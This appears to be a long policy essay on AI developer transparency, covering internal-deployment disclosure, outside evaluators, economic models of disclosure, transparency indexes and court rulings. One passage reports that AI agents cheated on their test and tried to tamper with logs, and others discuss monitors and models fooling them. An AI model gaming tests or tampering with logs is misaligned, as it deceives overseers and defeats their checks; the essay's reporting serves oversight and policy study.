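A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, especially if it writes the company's code or helps train its successor. Companies publish most system cards too late to warn people about the risks during this period.

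Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 and the EU's Code require some reporting on internal use but do not specify what information developers should disclose. They propose a list of questions in four groups:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests of AI research skills, and the share of computing power that goes to internal models |
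| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits, who has access, and what it does after worrying behaviour |

Their definition of an internal model is broader than usual because it includes publicly available models that the company also uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or running core systems. Under the usual definition, a developer could stop reporting on a model's internal work as soon as it released the model, even if that work became riskier.

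Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has risks. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power to internal research could reveal a company's strategy and push its rivals to speed up. Describing the monitoring could help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, avoid it. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest reporting test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

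The proposal would not remove every objection. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. A company may also still fear that regulators will dislike what they learn. Charnock and colleagues argue that finding such problems early is in the company's interest, which is true of many accidents but less true of a profitable practice that merely looks bad.

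Under the proposal, outsiders could have asked before the Hugging Face attack about a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said in its August post that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other use of models with tools. It has since extended the monitoring to all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol, and estimates that this uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

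Anthropic's policy comes closer to the proposal than OpenAI's. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those the company has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, regardless of when staff begin to use the model. OpenAI tests some internal agents but still promises to publish only for "major deployments".

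### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Companies can make their claims more credible by letting outsiders check them. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it thinks the deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible". In the newer framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice.

Anthropic's rules require an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the company's trust asks for one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the company's executives, board or trust decide that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether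 they agree with its conclusions.

The reviewers get almost the whole report, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. They also judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency. This is close to the last step of the proportionality test, carried out by people who have seen the redacted text. But a review may never become compulsory if Anthropic keeps concluding that its models fall short of the threshold.

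The evaluator METR negotiated access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could approve which of its unpublished evidence METR made public. A company could therefore keep unfavorable unpublished evidence out of the public report without blocking the report.

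METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had narrower limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their report, which came out in late August. The report includes a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

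That statement is useful because the investigators had seen the redacted text, whereas readers have only the company's word. It does not cover evidence outside the investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators learned a lot about that week, including that agents had worked out a general way to cheat on their test within four hours and had later tried to tamper with logs. But the report can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, because it covers only one week.

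There are good reasons to limit an investigation, since a small team can study a week of records more carefully than a year of them. OpenAI was also not obliged to let anyone in. The problem is that a company can choose the limits and still benefit from calling the result independent. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct or at least review those investigations.

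OpenAI began a more regular arrangement on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will work on site. The company's protocols cover the scope of the work, conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and the timing of publication. An evaluator's independence depends on these points, and written terms at least let outsiders see what the company has agreed to.

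### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The question of what employees may tell an evaluator had become public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

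Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

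OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had shared or which rule they had broken.

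Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that lets evaluators see secret work needs its staff to respect limits on what they share, and will probably let fewer evaluators in if they don't. But evaluators also need staff who will answer awkward questions and point out what the official account omits. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

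An employee who believes that their company is hiding a serious danger from its evaluator, METR, would be safer telling the state than telling METR. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover a report to METR, because it is neither a public authority nor a reporting channel inside the company.

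## What developers disclose when the choice is theirs

Company policies and state laws leave many disclosures optional, but a developer may still have a commercial reason to make them. Customers who hear nothing about a model's safety might assume the worst and buy from a competitor. If that pressure were strong enough, developers would disclose everything, even where laws leave them discretion with words such as "appropriate". In 1981, economists worked out the conditions under which this should happen, and later economic models showed that it easily fails.

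### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981) explained the argument with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers cannot see inside. The seller knows the number and may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. They assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors.

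Economists call this unravelling. Suppose that AI developers test their models for safety, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. At first, only developers with scores above 0.8 publish. The silent developers then have an average score of 0.4, so customers pay them for 0.4, and those with scores between 0.4 and 0.8 would earn more by publishing. Once they publish, the silent average falls to 0.2, and developers between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to publish. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

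Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same pattern when a salesperson tries to persuade a buyer, and suggested that such models could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator. The listener's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable.

The result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience can check a statement later, which makes lying unprofitable. The audience must also know that the developer has the information, draw the right conclusion from silence, and agree with other customers about which results are good. Grossman gives a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world as an example of a statement that can't be checked. A developer's claim to have tested a model "extensively" can't be checked either.

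### When disclosure has a cost

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a simplified version of Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which publishing has a fixed cost, *c*. This cost might be the work of verifying a result or the value of the information to competitors.

Let *T* be the score at which a developer would earn the same either way. Developers below *T* stay silent. With scores spread evenly, their average is *T*/2, which is what customers pay them. A developer at *T* gets *T* − *c* by publishing and *T*/2 by staying silent, so:

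*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

If the cost of publishing is 0.1, every developer scoring below 0.2, the lowest fifth, therefore stays silent. A developer scoring 0.15 would get 0.05 by publishing and 0.1 by staying silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes.

Customers in this model still learn from a developer's silence that it is in the lowest fifth. But the model treats disclosure as equally costly for every developer, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticized. The developer with the most efficient training method may lose the most by describing it. Smith notes that companies tend to hide good news when it would encourage competitors to produce more. Silence about training methods is therefore weaker evidence of a bad product than silence about a safety test.

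Better tests may also lead developers to disclose more. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed the cut-off for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result harms a company more. This is an argument for standard tests, even where developers don't have to publish the results.

### When nobody knows whether the developer ran the test

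A 1985 model by Dye assumes that publishing costs nothing but that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has any information. A developer that never tested whether its AI model can help with pathogens has no score to publish and can't prove that it has none. A developer with a bad score can therefore stay silent and hope customers think it never ran the test.

Let *p* be the chance that a developer did not run the test. Untested models have an average score of 0.5, and they make up a share *p* of all models. Developers hiding a score below *T* make up a share (1 − *p*)*T*, and their average score is *T*/2. The average for all silent developers is therefore:

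[*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*T* × *T*/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*]

Customers pay silent developers this average. A developer at the cut-off earns the same by publishing, so the average must equal *T*. Multiplying out gives:

(1 − *p*)*T*² + 2*pT* − *p* = 0, which gives *T* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*)

The cut-off is about 0.41 if half of developers run the test (*p* = 0.5) and about 0.24 if 90% run it (*p* = 0.1). The table applies the formula to 100 developers.

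| Chance that a developer ran the test | Cut-off | Publish a score | Hide a score | Have no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

### What the models predict about testing rules

If a law made every developer run the test, and everyone knew that they had, *p* and the cut-off would both be zero. Developers would then publish their scores voluntarily, provided that publishing cost them nothing.

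Partial compliance would achieve much less. When the share of developers who run the test rises from half to three-quarters, the number hiding a score rises from 21 to 25, because more of them have a bad score to hide. At 90%, the number is still 22. Silence does become more informative as more developers run the test, since about 29% of silent developers are hiding a score when half run it, compared with 68% when 90% do.

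Requiring developers to list the tests they have run, even without results, would also remove the ambiguity. If the list included a pathogen test and the model card had no score for it, customers would suspect a bad result. But a listing rule doesn't give anyone a reason to run the test. In the model, customers treat a developer they know hasn't tested as average, so testing costs money and on average gains nothing. A developer that already suspects a bad result has even less reason to test, at least until customers start treating a missing test as a bad sign. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their internal governance practices too closely.

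California's SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to run, so if a transparency report contains no pathogen score, an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and left out the score.

Neither rule reduces the cost of publishing. If publishing costs 0.1, the lowest fifth will stay silent even if everyone knows they ran the test, unless a regulator orders them to publish. Another option is to let someone else decide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators keep editorial control of their report. The developer could ask them to remove material that is sensitive for commercial or security reasons, but not merely unfavourable findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits.

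Real companies also publish more bad news than these theoretical models predict. Smith suggests several reasons, including fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for openness. Some AI developers publish worrying results about their own models, so we can't infer from the theory how much they disclose.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a group of researchers centred on Stanford. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model, such as whether the company discloses what it pays the people who label its data. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point.

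For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports answering the 100 questions. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

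| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who wrote the reports | Researchers | Companies | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got 72 and AI21 Labs got 66. Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) were in the middle. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

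No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) republished the 2025 edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, finished between fourth and ninth place on the index. If unravelling worked well, companies would compete to reach the top. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

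A company's customers seem to make some difference to how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data, which few people using a chatbot at home would do. The comparison covers only a few companies, and IBM's high score raises the business sellers' average, but the other three still averaged 59.

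### What companies leave out

The average score varied widely by topic in 2025:

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subject matter of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
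| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release process and updates | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers and other developers | 75% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for the final training run, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Developers certainly know how much computing power they used, so they probably stay silent because disclosure could hurt them. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Companies facing copyright lawsuits also have a reason not to describe their training data.

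Some companies disclose a lot despite these drawbacks. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency. But the drawbacks of disclosure differ between companies. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, so describing it fully probably gave a leading competitor less useful information than describing OpenAI's flagship would have.

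The index's results on testing resemble Dye's model. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations when they released the model. High capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk may be used in a lawsuit against the company. Readers can't tell whether the other nine companies had bad results, had good results they did not bother to publish, or had not run the tests.

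Even the published evaluations are hard to check. Two companies released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Why the scores are hard to compare over time

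Wan and colleagues made some questions stricter, so the fall in the average from 58 to 41 does not by itself show that companies became less open. They made the change because companies had been earning points for information nobody could use. For example, a company could once get a point by listing "text generation" among several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to name the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

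The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored below average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. The drop matters because companies that write their own reports can disclose facts that are not yet public. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much on average, although companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general.

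In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Much of that year's rise therefore came about because the researchers asked for the information, and might not have happened without the index.

Comparing the same companies removes one source of error. Of the nine scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 despite the stricter questions. Individual disclosures are better evidence still:

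| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing on the supplier |
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing on the size |
| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |

These cases show that some companies stopped disclosing a kind of information they had previously published. The size of the overall decline can't be measured from them, because only nine questions stayed exactly the same.

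### An automated index with different results

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used a cheaper method in *AI Transparency Atlas*, costing less than $3 in total. Their software searched the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models classified each topic by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

Safety counts for much more in this index. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the score, critical risks such as cyberattacks 20%, and training data 15%. Leading developers including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points, compared with 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety.

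xAI is therefore among the best in one index and joint last in the other. Part of the gap may be real, because Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the later Grok 4.1. The choice of topics matters too. A developer that writes at length about refusals and jailbreaks but says nothing about its data, energy use or customers will do far better in the *Atlas*.

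The automated judgements may also be unreliable. Wan and colleagues found that their AI agent often discovered documents the researchers had missed, but it also retrieved material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check what it found. The *Atlas* is useful for finding gaps across many models, but its 80% for xAI does not mean that the company's safety documentation is 80% adequate.

### Model cards for open-weight models

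Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the model card may be the only safety information a user receives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had model cards, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

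The researchers searched the documentation for safety keywords. They found words related to information security for 288 models and words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256. This method probably overstates how much users learn, since a statement that nobody had tested a model for biological risks could count as a mention. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards contain warnings about "harmful content" but no explanation of how anyone tested for it or when the safeguards fail.

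Mamirov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A user comparing two models might therefore miss a warning that both cards contain.

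Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card said about governance. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, and the developer's identity mattered far more. This gives little support to the idea that users avoid poorly documented models, since the most popular ones should then have had fuller cards. But every model in the sample was already popular, so the study can't show whether bad documentation keeps a model out of the top 500. In Grossman's account, sellers disclose because buyers will pay more, but most people download these models for free.

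### Did disclosure rise when it became compulsory?

Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher in the 2025 index than those that had not, but the gap shrinks to about four points without IBM. This is weak evidence that the Code made companies more open. The researchers chose the models in May 2025, before the Code came out, and companies finished responding that September, almost a year before the Commission could impose fines. Wan and colleagues think the Code had not yet affected the scores. Signing was also voluntary, and more open companies may have found it easier to sign.

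Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the Code. He and his colleagues disclose this, and their cautious interpretation of the gap hardly favours the Code.

The largest developers published no public summaries of their training data for months after the duty to do so took effect, but the AI Accountability Lab counted dozens of summaries once the Commission could impose fines. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine led to more disclosure than the duty alone.

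Developers released new models during those months, which may also have contributed, and the researchers may have become better at finding the documents. Many summaries lacked the required list of crawled websites, so compulsory disclosure seems to have produced more documents but not always the information that website owners needed most.

The index has no evidence on SB 53 because the researchers finished scoring before it took effect. A new edition with the same questions could help show whether legal requirements change what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues aligned their questions on training data with the EU's template, so they expect scores on that topic to rise. The template does not cover usage. If training data scores rose while usage scores stayed flat at the same companies, that would suggest the EU's law caused the rise. A rise in both would suggest that companies had become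 more open for some other reason.

### Do these scores measure anything useful?

Critics object that a transparency index counts disclosures without measuring whether anyone can use them. Some of the index's rules support this objection. In 2025, a company could earn a point by saying that it lacked a piece of information and naming who had it. The company Writer got full marks for usage data, yet no company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. It is useful to know who has the information, but a reader who sees a score of 100% would expect the information itself.

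*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of the objection. Bommasani and Kevin Klyman co-wrote the paper and both worked on the 2025 index, but the paper still says it is unclear what effect each of the index's data questions is meant to have. It describes three fallacies in policies on training data.

Shen and colleagues describe a specification gap, which opens when a law requires information that can't achieve the law's aim. A photographer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her pictures can't find out from a general description of the data. She needs what the paper calls membership access, a way to submit a picture and learn whether it is in the dataset. California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information, but that doesn't tell a particular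 person whether theirs is included. A developer could get full marks on an index for a disclosure that answers neither person's question.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can check. Questioning a model can't establish that a text was absent from its training data, because the model may have memorised the text without ever repeating it. Outsiders also can't find out whether the people in the data consented, or whether the company paid its data workers what it says it did. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from workers or suppliers who know a disclosure is false. The index has the same weakness, because it scores what companies say and the researchers have no access to the training data.

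The third fallacy is to assume that accurate information will change outcomes. It may change nothing if people don't understand it or can't act on it. The paper cites an earlier study of 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures were often ineffective or counterproductive, partly because companies found loopholes. A long system card could also be counterproductive if customers take its length as a sign of safety.

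These criticisms are a convincing warning against treating a score of 80 as twice as good as a score of 40, but a less convincing reason to stop counting disclosures. A count across companies can show that none of them discloses the overlap between its training data and its tests, which a careful reading of one excellent system card could not. Wan and colleagues have also tried to make points harder to earn, for example by requiring code and prompts before they call a test reproducible.

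A count of disclosures is least reliable for information that outsiders don't know exists. If a developer ran two pathogen tests and published only the reassuring one, it could still earn the point for evaluating risks. To notice the omission, the researchers would need a list of the tests the developer had run.

The index has led to some new disclosures. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they kept their commitments to protect model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 described their security measures, some because the researchers asked. Nobody has shown whether those descriptions led any company to protect its models better.

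## How courts decide whether a disclosure is enough or too much

Transparency indexes can use only what developers publish or agree to tell researchers, but a court can order a company to hand over the rest. If a law requires "meaningful" information, the judge must decide whether what the company told a particular person was meaningful. If the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses.

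European courts have mostly heard from people asking them to make companies explain more, while American courts have mostly heard from companies asking them to stop states from requiring so much disclosure.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) is one of the most detailed European rulings on a qualifier in a transparency rule. The dispute began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

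CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15, people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

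Austrian authorities disagreed about whether this was enough. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain more, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court agreed that the company had broken the GDPR. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, refused because it thought the company had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

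CK challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted her to receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

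Interpretations of "meaningful" now ranged from one vague sentence to a formula and a year of scores. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the word required.

### Why a formula is not enough

The judges began by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The English word, "meaningful", can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account.

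The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, which CK could hardly do without knowing the reasons for the refusal. The court concluded that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used.

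Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard by itself. The company must explain its method even if it is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The table applies this reasoning to three explanations that Dun & Bradstreet could have given CK. The details in the last one are invented.

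| Explanation | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | No, because it doesn't help her understand the refusal |
| The complete formula | Not by itself, because few customers could follow it |
| A list of the data used, with a statement that two more years at her address would have led to approval | Probably, if it is true |

The last explanation resembles level 4 of IEEE 7001, which the hypothetical hiring tool did not reach. If an employer used the tool to reject applicants automatically, the GDPR could still require the employer to give them this kind of explanation.

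An explanation that is easy to understand can still be hard to check. Dun & Bradstreet could cite CK's address when her age had counted for more. The word "actually" makes such an answer unlawful, but CK would have trouble proving that the answer was false. The Vienna court worried about this because it had clear indications that the company's information was wrong. The CJEU replied that CK had a separate right to see the data about her, including the credit profile the company had generated. If the real profile differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain the difference.

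### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to tell CK nothing more. Austrian law supported that argument, because it generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body applies the principle of proportionality to weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person may see. It may allow only partial disclosure, but trade secret concerns should not be a reason to withhold everything.

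Suppose the credit formula used a ranking of neighbourhoods that competitors would like to copy. Dun & Bradstreet would show it to the authority, which might let the company keep the ranking secret as long as it told CK that her address had lowered her score, and roughly by how much.

The GDPR gives companies less control than California's SB 53, under which nobody has to approve a developer's redactions. A company can claim that something is secret, but someone else decides whether the claim is strong enough. This procedure could be slow if many people used it, because officials would have to study each formula and might need an expert, as the Vienna court did.

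This process can be slow. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court had found in her favour. It then returned the case to the national court in Vienna, which still had to decide what the company must tell her.

### Drivers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed these decisions, which would have exempted them from the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

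Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help drivers get around its fraud checks. The court did not accept this as a reason not to tell drivers why they had lost their work. Ola had to tell drivers about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on them.

The Amsterdam judges expected companies to explain the main factors in a decision and their relative weight. The Court of Justice later left national courts more choice, because it suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. Knowing the weights may be more useful to a driver who wants to contest a decision. If cancelled trips carried the most weight, for example, the driver would know to check whether the company had counted them correctly.

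The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties because it had not properly complied in the cases of two drivers. The penalty grew daily, which gave Uber a reason to stop arguing about how much disclosure was enough.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a well-known American case, ended with much less disclosure. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that using the report violated his constitutional right to due process because he couldn't check its accuracy.

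The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the report and could check the information behind the score, because it came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. He could not see how the tool weighted that information, but the court thought this acceptable as long as the judge had other grounds for the sentence and the score did not determine it.

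The court did require future COMPAS reports to include a written warning to judges that, among other things, the company has kept secret how it weights the factors, the scores are based on data about groups, and some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risks too often. The warning may make a judge more cautious about the score, but it does not help a defendant show that the score is wrong.

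CK therefore had a stronger right to an explanation over a phone contract than Loomis had over a prison sentence, mainly because the GDPR gave her a specific right to information, while Loomis had to argue that the Constitution required it. The Wisconsin judges also made less use of their power to examine information withheld from the public. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem.

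### The tests US courts use for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which includes some freedom not to speak. Companies have this protection too, so a developer can argue that a transparency law forces it to say things against its will. The court then has to choose how strictly to examine the law:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
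|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer*, from a 1985 case on a lawyer's advertising | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson*, from a 1980 case | Most other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, if the law dictates its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and no less restrictive alternative would work |

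Intermediate scrutiny resembles the first two steps of the proportionality test, suitability and necessity. But in CK's case the company had to justify withholding information, whereas a US state has to justify demanding it. The choice of test often determines the outcome, because few laws survive strict scrutiny.

Judge Milan Smith explained how to choose in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. The reports also had to include statistics on the posts the companies had flagged in each category. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued.

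A lower court used the lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that the companies would only be describing policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and applied strict scrutiny. It reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and that the companies had no economic reason to write them. The reports would also reveal a company's opinions on politically charged questions, such as whether a post about election fraud was misinformation.

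California called the law a transparency measure about a product. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" and gave the example of a law requiring a social media company to publish its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want that information, but their interest wouldn't make it commercial.

The court found that AB 587 probably went further than necessary. A narrower law could, for instance, require companies to disclose whether they moderated certain kinds of content without making them publish definitions. Smith did not promise that such a law would be upheld. The court's order covered only the reports on the listed categories, and the duty to publish terms of service was not part of the appeal.

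### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

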